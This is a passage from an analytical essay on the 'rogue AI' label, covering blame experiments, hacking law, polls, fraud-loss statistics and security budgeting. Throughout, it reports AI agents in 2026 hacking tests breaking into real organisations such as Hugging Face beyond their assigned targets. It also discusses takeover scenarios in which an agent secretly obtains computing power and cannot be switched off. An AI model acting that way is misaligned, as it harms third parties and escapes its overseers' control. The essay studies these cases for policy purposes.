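| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the AI much more, and the user much less, when the AI hacked without being told to than when the user misused it, even though the word "rogue" was never used. They still judged people more severely than AIs for the same conduct. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human's average blame was 94.

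Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants treated the developer as an important cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. People can therefore blame an AI heavily and still hold its developer responsible. But these participants knew what the developer had done because the story described it. A reader who sees only that an agent "went rogue" isn't told about any skipped or ignored tests, and that omission may matter more than the choice of verb.

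Participants who rate each party separately can blame everyone, but jurors often have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100 per cent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of division with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors in cases such as one in which an AI system deleted business data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it, and 36 per cent of them assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

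One juror at first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI's share was reassigned, the juror raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, and cut the company's to 30, rather than the 55 it would have had if it had received the AI's share. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Some of that was arithmetic, because jurors who scale up every remaining share also increase the victim's. After the researchers allowed for this, leakage remained in 26 of 95 responses.

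This experiment did not vary the wording, but it tested whether mock jurors who saw more human qualities in AI also blamed it more. The correlations were weak at most (0.12 and 0.11). This is hard to reconcile with Joo's result, although the jurors rated the human qualities of AI systems they used every day, not those in the stories. The finding suggests that some jurors would still blame the AI if the word "rogue" were avoided.

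None of these experiments tested "going rogue" in a news report about a security incident. The stories also differ from the 2026 cases. In the Hugging Face attack, one company had developed the model, run the agents and set their task, so there was no separate user to blame. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that people might judge a hacking instruction differently if it was given as part of an authorised security exercise. The evidence supports the critics' view that how a story describes an AI can affect blame, but it does not establish that agent language generally benefits developers.

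### Criminal intent when nobody ordered the break-in

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown weakness to enter another organisation's systems would clearly commit a crime, but that the question is harder when an AI agent does this without instruction.

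A prosecutor could not simply use the agent's reasoning text as evidence of the company's intent. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. A Just Security article explains that a person acts "knowingly" if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they don't know it is illegal. The prosecutor would therefore need to find someone at the company who knew that the agents were entering other people's systems. Some OpenAI staff had seen an agent reach the internet before July, but that is not the same as knowing agents would break into Hugging Face.

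In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under this law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm case. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988 as an experiment, and it disabled thousands of computers. An appeal court upheld his conviction because he intended to access the computers without authorisation, whether or not he intended the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, had told its agents to exploit only their assigned targets.

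In the legal alert *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) look to recklessness instead. They point out that one provision of the Act already contains a recklessness standard, and they think it could apply to a company that deliberately disabled safeguards while keeping an outside connection. But in that provision, recklessness applies to the damage. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally, which is the same difficulty as before.

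Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, nevertheless believes the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Calo is more doubtful. He said the required recklessness means being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual legal meaning, which is consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so they may disagree partly about how to define recklessness.

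The vagueness of "rogue" already shows in this debate. In September 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who created "models that are going rogue" with the intention of committing a crime, but should not punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal later altered. Both examples involve a criminal, so both are closer to misuse. He did not address the case the senators had most reason to ask about, in which a company's own test breaks into somebody else's systems without anyone intending it.

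Victims may have better prospects in civil court, where the burden of proof is lower. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. However, the Act excludes claims for negligent software design, so a victim who mainly objects to the way a developer built its model may do better under ordinary negligence law. Nobody has tested either approach with the Hugging Face break-in. The company's head, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that developers should be accountable for such mistakes but that he would not take legal action at that time.

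### California's bar on the autonomy defence

Companies have already tried to blame an AI system in civil cases. Petersen and Almor cite a dispute in which Air Canada denied responsibility for false information from its chatbot. The airline lost after suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

California has since ruled out a defence of this kind. The governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies only to civil cases, so it does not affect the question of criminal intent.

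If the haulage firm were in California and its employees sued over the payroll accident, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent had exported their records on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the export, because the law allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. It could also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, such as the supplier that sold it the agent. The law therefore still allows the dispute among companies that Crawford describes.

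The employees would also still have to prove their case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that existing law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill removed one possible defense to such a claim, but it did not impose the strict liability on developers that Weil would prefer. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed even this limited change.

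The law also governs only what defendants may argue. In the data-loss case that Nguyen and colleagues used, 37 per cent of responses assigned some fault to the AI, although no defence lawyer had suggested it. If real jurors moved part of that fault to the victim, the victim would receive less money, even if the company had never blamed its AI.

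## Whether the term draws attention away from human attackers

Some critics of the term "rogue AI" are concerned mainly with how it affects preparation for future attacks. They argue that people who fear machines acting on their own will give less attention to the criminals and spies who use AI as a tool. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. The reasoning is that public attention is limited, so a month of headlines about escaped AI agents leaves less room for fraud, espionage and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Public concern about those crimes would then fall, and politicians and companies would do less about them.

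The hypothesis is older than the incidents of 2026. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Britain's House of Lords similarly called fears for human existence exaggerated, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, which included security risks such as cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords considered catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

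### What security experts said in 2026

"It's the humans that we need to watch out for," Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in a CNN report carried by CTV News. "AI is just the tool." Jud Dressler of the cyber insurer Resilience said that criminals now use AI at every stage of an attack but that a human still runs the attack. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike pointed out that the summer's break-ins had happened under special test conditions, and said that an ordinary ChatGPT user is not going to break into the FBI by accident.

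These three were comparing the size of two threats, and none of them said that the public had become less worried about criminals. Their comparison could be right even if nobody has been distracted. Etzioni also called the recent incidents a "canary in the coal mine", so he evidently wanted people to notice them. His remark about the tool fits the GTG-1002 spying campaign well, but not the Hugging Face attack, which no person directed.

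Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne came closer to saying that attention is being diverted. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the news site CyberScoop, reports his view that businesses and the maintainers of open-source software should be strengthening their systems, while policymakers should be discussing new solutions. Instead, he said, he saw "cybersecurity being used essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity.) He was complaining about how specialists and officials spend their time, not about what the public fears. He too thought the incidents were worth taking seriously.

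Other experts in the article disputed the warnings themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would break into computers, stay on them or evade the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, almost all of which are in data centres.

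The dispute matters here because attention to rogue AI is wasted only if the threat is small or far off. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, suggested a way round Tait's objection. He told Gulf News that an agent might obtain computing power from a cloud company, either by paying for it or by running on someone's account without the owner's knowledge. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought even this was unrealistic for now, since very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host such models. If Thickstun and Tait are right, time spent on an AI takeover of the internet would do little for a hospital facing ransomware this year. Their objections do not apply to the uninstructed break-ins of 2026, which did not require copying any models.

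### The opposite claim

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues the opposite. Someone who hears a new reason to fear AI does not normally become less afraid of the old ones, according to the essay, and may well become more afraid. Aguirre, for example, has raised concerns about both autonomous AI and human attackers. In the same interview in which he described an AI system that nobody could unplug, he said it was not hard to imagine an adversary using AI to hack critical infrastructure for ransom or for geopolitical reasons.

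The essay allows for exceptions. In politics, people have limited focus, and an opponent who hears five arguments may attack only the weakest. A fixed budget also has to be divided. So a person's worries may reinforce one another while the programmes that address them compete for funds.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, involved 4,800 Americans. All were recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for gender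 and political ideology.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would respond to differences in content rather than tone.

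Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked in a single question about both AI's "capability" to cause each outcome and how likely it was to do so. They realised that this mixed different things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment used all three measures.

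The table gives the average effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
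| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

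The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks would have fallen. Only one rating fell, that of impact in the second experiment, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment did not find the same drop. Based on its results, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

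In the third experiment, all four groups rated immediate risks higher than existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) on both capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally on impact.

The experiments give weaker support to the idea that fear of one risk increases fear of another. The LessWrong essay says they show a clear rise in concern about immediate risks, but after adjustment the rise was significant only in the first experiment. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present ones.

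### How far the experiments apply to "rogue AI"

The headlines in these experiments concerned the possible end of humanity, whereas a headline about a rogue agent usually reports a break-in at a particular company, which readers might well count as an immediate risk. The present harms that Hoes and Gilardi emphasise include biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, but not ransomware, bank fraud or spying. Their results therefore suggest how people handle several worries about AI at once, but do not directly measure concern about human attackers.

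Ratings can also miss distraction, because a participant can give every risk a nine. Limited attention would show up more clearly if people had to rank the risks or divide a budget among them. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two experiments, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. The security manager of the hypothetical haulage firm could remain as worried about stolen passwords as before and still devote the year's only staff training day to AI agents, a change that a survey of her concerns would not detect.

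Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also cannot measure what readers lose when stories about rogue AI displace other news, because the control group read nothing. The experiments added headlines to what people had already read that day, but an editor who puts a rogue agent story on the front page has to move another story off it. If that story was about a new kind of invoice fraud, readers lose information they would otherwise have had. Reading five headlines once also cannot reproduce the effect of a summer of coverage, and the experiments took place two years before the Hugging Face attack.

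Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They argue that concern rises more when messages deal with nearby harms such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, and report that their own message tests support this. Several of them work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out which messages work. If they are right, extinction warnings hold too little attention to displace much else. But a story about a break-in at a named company may hold attention better, because it describes a nearby harm.

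*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, still calls the distraction question contested. It says that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals. It also says that human-like language may make speculative machines vivid, but that nobody has yet established how much the language itself contributes.

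### What pollsters asked after the break-ins

Polls from the autumn of 2026 show that fear of autonomous AI had not overtaken fear of people who use it. YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models "will act on their own to harm people", in CBS's words, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

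Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked people which of two risks concerned them more. "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" was chosen by 52 per cent and "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" by 33 per cent, while 12 per cent gave no opinion. The university's announcement opened by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so the subject already had public attention. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This group and the 52 per cent must overlap, so at least about a quarter of respondents had that concern but were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents.

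A forced choice is closer to a test of limited attention than separate ratings are, but the question's wording makes the answers less informative about cybersecurity. "Harm to humanity" suggests war or mass death, and someone who lost her savings to a phone scam that used a cloned voice might not count that as harm to humanity. "Humans" could mean a fraudster, a foreign army or an employer. A separate broadcast, CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*, reported that a large share of Americans believed other countries could use AI models to do harm, so some respondents who feared human users may have had governments in mind rather than criminals.

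Another poll asked about AI hacking without mentioning a human attacker. In October, Ipsos asked Americans about the risks of AI's growth in a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 per cent saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", the largest share for any danger it covers. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. One respondent may have imagined OpenAI's agents and another a criminal gang with a chatbot, and both would have given the same answer. A reporter could therefore use the figure in a story about either rogue AI or cybercrime without being clearly wrong. Asking half the sample about "criminals using AI to hack secure computer systems" would have shown how much mentioning a human attacker changes the answers.

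Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it, but his own main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. This is only one person's answer, though it fits the experiments, in which frightening stories about the future did not displace worries about the present.

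### Whether concern had changed since the spring

The term may still have drawn attention away from human attackers, because the majority more concerned about human users could have been larger before July. If 65 per cent of Americans had held that view in June, for example, then 52 per cent in September would be a sharp fall. To find out, someone would have had to ask the same question before and after July. Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, which the university described as little changed from March. The summer's break-ins apparently did not change the general view of AI much, although the question doesn't separate concern about rogue agents from concern about criminals.

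Before the incidents, people feared both malicious use of AI and AI becoming autonomous. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (August 2025) sorted the reasons people gave for calling AI unsafe into categories that included "Malicious Use by Bad Actors" and "AI Becoming Autonomous/Terminator Scenario".

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported on 20 October that, in a Chapman University survey, Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared cyberterrorism. The report followed months of stories about rogue agents, but the survey doesn't show that coverage of the Hugging Face attack drew attention away from cyberterrorism, because the interviews took place before the attack. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report that gives the survey's method, dates them to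 7–21 April, nearly three months earlier.

The 2026 edition was also the first to ask specifically about AI, so there is no earlier ranking to support the Marketplace presenter's description of AI as "climbing the ranks". Of the 1,221 adults in the sample, 51.9 per cent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7 per cent feared its effect on the economy. Both harms could come entirely from people using AI as they intended.

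### Attention in newsrooms and government

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom the LessWrong essay quotes, distinguishes distraction in individuals' opinions from distraction in the work of groups that lobby for new policies. He once believed the distraction argument but now says he was wrong about both. He wrote that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners for AI safety and campaigners for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together. He said he had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published their study.

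The essay itself partly disagrees with him. It claims that Trump administration officials are willing to discuss the risk of extinction once someone has a chance to explain it, but that the ethics campaigners have made the word "safety" so unwelcome to these officials that it is hard to get them to listen. If so, concern about present harms made it harder to raise concern about future ones, the reverse of what *Nature* feared. One reader of the essay noted that Hoes and Gilardi had not tested for an effect in that direction.

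Other researchers still believe institutions can be distracted even if individuals are not. The 2026 review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that are already well documented. The hypothesis about institutions is harder to test than the one about individuals. A minister's speech about rogue AI may replace one about ransomware, or it may lead to rules on passwords and monitoring that also hinder ransomware gangs.

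Focusing on either kind of attacker may also draw attention away from ordinary faults. In 2024 a security company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. The outage involved neither a rogue agent nor a criminal, though Gulf News mentions it as a glimpse of what an AI takeover of the internet might do.

Specialists' priorities may be easier to track than those of governments. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of Americans by the Institute for Security and Technology, which opened on 30 April 2026 and closed just before the Hugging Face incident. The institute therefore happens to have a record of what these people thought before "rogue AI" filled the headlines. Repeating the survey with the same people could show whether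 their concern about human attackers had fallen.

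## What the records of harm say about priorities

Polls measure what people fear, but dividing up a security budget also requires knowing how much harm each danger has done. The evidence on AI misuse comes from victims' complaints and surveys of breached companies. The evidence on agents that act without instructions consists of incident counts, which are based mostly on developers' own disclosures and don't include the cost of the damage.

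### Money lost to fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 internet crime complaints from 2025 that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893,346,472. This was 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses reported across all internet crime complaints that year. The average loss per AI complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints.

Nearly all of this money went to fraudsters rather than hackers. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71 per cent. The FBI groups five crimes as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets and SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. Together they accounted for about $6.3 million, less than 1 per cent. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their recorded losses were zero. That figure is not a credible measure of harm, because the FBI warns that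 some organisations give no amount and that its ransomware figures leave out lost business, wages and repairs.

The "AI related" label means only that a complaint refers to AI. A complaint about shares in a bogus AI company would qualify even if the fraudster wrote every message himself, while a victim who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages would not mention AI. Investment scams cost more than $8 billion in all, which the FBI takes as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the gap between that sum and the AI-related losses would also exist if most of those fraudsters had not used AI. If AI had played a part in every investment scam, the total for AI-related losses would be about $8.9 billion, ten times the published figure.

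Even a correct total would overstate the harm AI added, because fraudsters ran investment scams long before chatbots and would have defrauded some of these victims anyway. The figures also can't show a trend yet, since the FBI did not use the label in earlier years.

### How often attackers used AI

IBM (2026) reported that one in four malicious breaches involved attackers who used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. These breaches cost $6 million on average, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The Ponemon Institute carried out the study, which covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The share rose by about nine percentage points from 16 per cent the previous year, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*, which IBM called a 56 per cent increase.

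Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so a firm cannot use the study to estimate its own chance of suffering one. The study does show how much the measured harm depends on which losses are counted. If each of the 602 organisations had one breach and all the breaches were malicious, attackers used AI in about 150 of them. At $6 million each, these would have cost $900 million, about as much as the losses reported in all 22,364 AI complaints to the FBI.

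IBM sells security software, so it benefits when customers worry about attackers with AI. But journalists later added some of the exaggeration. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* reported that the average cost of a breach had risen from $4.99 million to $6 million in a year. IBM had given both figures for the same year, and the $6 million covered only breaches involving AI. CTV News left out the word "malicious" and reported that AI had "driven" one in four of all data breaches.

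A worse case is a misreported figure from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. According to the headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of recent breaches. But in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31 per cent is the share of breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Verizon made the mistake easy to make by adding, in the same sentence, that AI was accelerating attacks.

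Verizon's own evidence about attackers and AI comes from a study with Anthropic. According to the security blog jcmunera, which predicted that headlines would oversimplify the results, the study covered 793 people or groups who had broken the rules for using Claude. The median offender asked for help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few asked about 40 or 50. These figures cover only customers whom Anthropic caught, some of whom may never have harmed anyone. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question whether an attacker's range of techniques is a good guide to how dangerous he is.

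### Counting uninstructed incidents

Published counts of uninstructed incidents run from three to tens of thousands, largely because the people counting use different units.

Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations during its tests. Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga co-founder who criticised the US definition of a control incident, gave two counts in his TechRadar article, one of the accounts that developers have published and a larger one of incidents he tallied himself. His company would get more business if the problem were bigger, as would Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems and keeps a ledger described in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* OpenAI counted the organisations it has notified about its agents' activity, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’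 of security incidents* reports the largest number, which unnamed sources gave to Axios.

| Count | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation |
| About 30 | Parnes, in TechRadar | Accounts published by four developers, July to October 2026 |
| 59 | Manifold Security, in IT Brew | Public reports of harmful actions that an agent's operator did not intend, July 2025 to September 2026 |
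| Over 80 | Parnes, in TechRadar | Incidents, about half of which reached outsiders |
| Over 100 | OpenAI, in Tom's Guide | Organisations notified up to 26 September 2026 |
| Tens of thousands | Unnamed sources, in Digital Trends | Episodes under investigation, including some from routine internal tests |

OpenAI alone notified more organisations than there are incidents in Parnes's tally, so one incident can have dozens of victims. The harm also varies greatly, from agents using other people's passwords to agents leaving messages on public wiki pages that the owners later had to clean up.

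Manifold's wording would include a hijacked agent, because the operator did not intend that harm either. Manifold found that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. In the rest, readers may be unable to tell whether an attacker was involved. OpenAI said in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that there is no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour, and that it is reviewing the most severe cases first. Its count of minor cases will therefore probably keep growing after the worst ones are public, even if its agents behave no worse.

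### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's figures seem to offer a proper rate. It disclosed three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 evaluation runs, and four of those runs attacked the same company. That is one run in about 23,500, or one incident in about 47,000 runs. The news site Lebanon24, summarising a sponsored article by an expert at the security company BeyondTrust, incorrectly reports that a laboratory disclosed "only" six incidents.

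This fraction excludes the January break-in, because its records were not among the 141,006. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that software had flagged for signs of internet access. That search gives a rate of four incidents in 481 million records, or about one in 120 million. Many of the 481 million records had nothing to do with hacking tests, so the lower rate is no more reassuring than the first.

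A useful rate would cover only runs in which a model had an open internet connection and could not finish its task. Anthropic did not report how many of the 141,006 runs met both conditions. When the UK's AI Security Institute left internet access on, agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 per cent of runs, and in 21 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic later built a simulated hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. In that test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

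The rate ranges from about four in 100,000 to four in five, depending on the conditions. None of these figures shows how often ordinary products fail. Eurasia Review makes this point about the UK tests, in which the institute had also switched off some safeguards.

### Why the two sets of figures do not compare

The FBI added up money that victims knew they had lost, while the incident counts mostly cover events involving AI that developers found in their own records. Fraud victims may not know that AI was involved, and developers may not know how much a break-in cost. People aged 60 or over reported 39 per cent of the AI losses in the FBI's figures, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly entered the systems of companies and public bodies.

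IBM's average of $4.99 million allows a rough comparison of the two. At that cost, the 40 or so of Parnes's incidents that reached outsiders would total about $200 million, and the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified would total about $500 million. Both sums are probably too high, because some victims only had to delete messages from a wiki, and both are still below the FBI's total of $893 million. But undisclosed incidents would add to them, and the FBI's total leaves out some kinds of cost that IBM includes, so the comparison suggests only that misuse has probably cost more so far.

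Future FBI totals may mix crimes people commit using AI with harm caused by AI agents acting without instructions. A company's complaint about an agent that broke into its systems uninstructed can carry the same label as a complaint about a cloned-voice scam, because both complaints refer to AI and the label does not show who directed it.

### How a yearly loss compares with a rare disaster

Expected yearly loss puts a loss that recurs every year and a disaster that may never happen on the same scale. It is the probability of an event in a given year multiplied by the loss it would cause. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000 in a year is an expected yearly loss of $100.

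A disaster's expected annual loss matches the FBI's figure of $893 million when its yearly probability equals $893 million divided by its cost. For a $10 billion disaster, that probability is about 9 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for larger disasters, and also using the $8.9 billion that AI misuse would have cost if AI had played a part in every investment scam.

| Size of the disaster | Yearly chance that matches $893 million | Yearly chance that matches $8.9 billion |
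|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 9% | 89% |
| $100 billion | 0.9% | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Someone who thinks uninstructed agents have a 15 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster should therefore expect such disasters to cost more, on average, than the reported fraud. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent should expect them to cost less. If the higher fraud estimate is right, both should expect fraud to cost more. So the uncertainty about AI's share of ordinary scams matters as much to the comparison as a tenfold disagreement about the disaster.

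No such disaster has happened yet, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance were 9 per cent a year, three years would pass without one about 75 per cent of the time (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91).

Expected loss also counts a single $10 billion loss as equal to ten losses of $1 billion. People may reasonably fear the single loss more, because it can bankrupt companies that would have survived the smaller ones, or close many hospitals at once.

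### The argument from catastrophe

People who give priority to rogue AI often argue from events that haven't happened yet, so no loss record includes them. According to Gulf News, Dario Amodei warned that the botnet he thought possible within six to twelve months could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without safeguards. The damage might keep growing if, as in Anthony Aguirre's scenario, an agent obtained its own computing power and could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting hold of money such as Bitcoin. The 2026 break-ins were limited partly because OpenAI and the AI Security Institute could shut down their own test runs. The cost of those incidents would therefore be a poor guide to the cost of one involving an agent that nobody could switch off.

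However, this argument can justify almost any budget. Amodei's warning, as reported, includes a date and a rough size but no probability, and the expected loss depends on the probability. Suppose an agent must escape its developer's control, find computing power elsewhere, survive attempts to stop it and then do $100 billion in damage. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole sequence has a 6.25 per cent chance and the expected loss is $6.25 billion. If each step has a 20 per cent chance, those figures fall to 0.16 per cent and $160 million. Both sets of numbers are invented, and no record of past incidents could show which is closer to the truth.

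Larger disasters make this worse. The highest estimate that Stix and colleagues found for the damage from a loss-of-control scenario was $550 trillion. With damage that large, a yearly chance of one in 600,000 means an expected loss of more than $900 million a year, while a chance of one in 60 million means about $9 million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities.

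Still, setting the budget at zero also requires a guess, either that the probability is negligible or that no spending would reduce it. Some of the steps can be tested. John Thickstun, who called an AI takeover of the internet unrealistic with current models, said the fear would be more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. Funding a search for that evidence would narrow the range of reasonable estimates whether or not the search found any. This is a much weaker argument for diverting a fixed share of the money now spent on fighting fraud, because that share would depend on the invented probability.

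Both rogue AI and human misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe. A criminal or a hostile state could direct a botnet of the kind Amodei described, and the losses would then count as misuse.

### Where the next dollar does most good

The next dollar in a budget should go where it prevents the most loss. Even perfect figures for expected loss would not be enough to determine where that is, because a large danger can cost more to reduce than a small one.

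Suppose the haulage firm expects to lose $400,000 a year to fraudsters who use AI to fake invoices and voices, and $50,000 a year to its own agent's uninstructed mistakes. It has already trained its staff and tightened its payment rules to prevent fraud. Another $10,000 of fraud training would cut the fraud losses by 5 per cent, saving $20,000. The same $10,000 would pay for a barrier that stops the agent from exporting records in bulk, which would cut the losses from the agent's mistakes by 60 per cent, saving $30,000. The firm should pay for the barrier first, even though it loses eight times as much to fraud.

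Once the firm has paid for the barrier, the next $10,000 should go to fraud training instead. The agent now causes only $20,000 of expected loss, and spending another $10,000 on it might save only $5,000. A firm that spent in proportion to total losses would put eight-ninths of its money into preventing fraud from the start and might never pay for the barrier.

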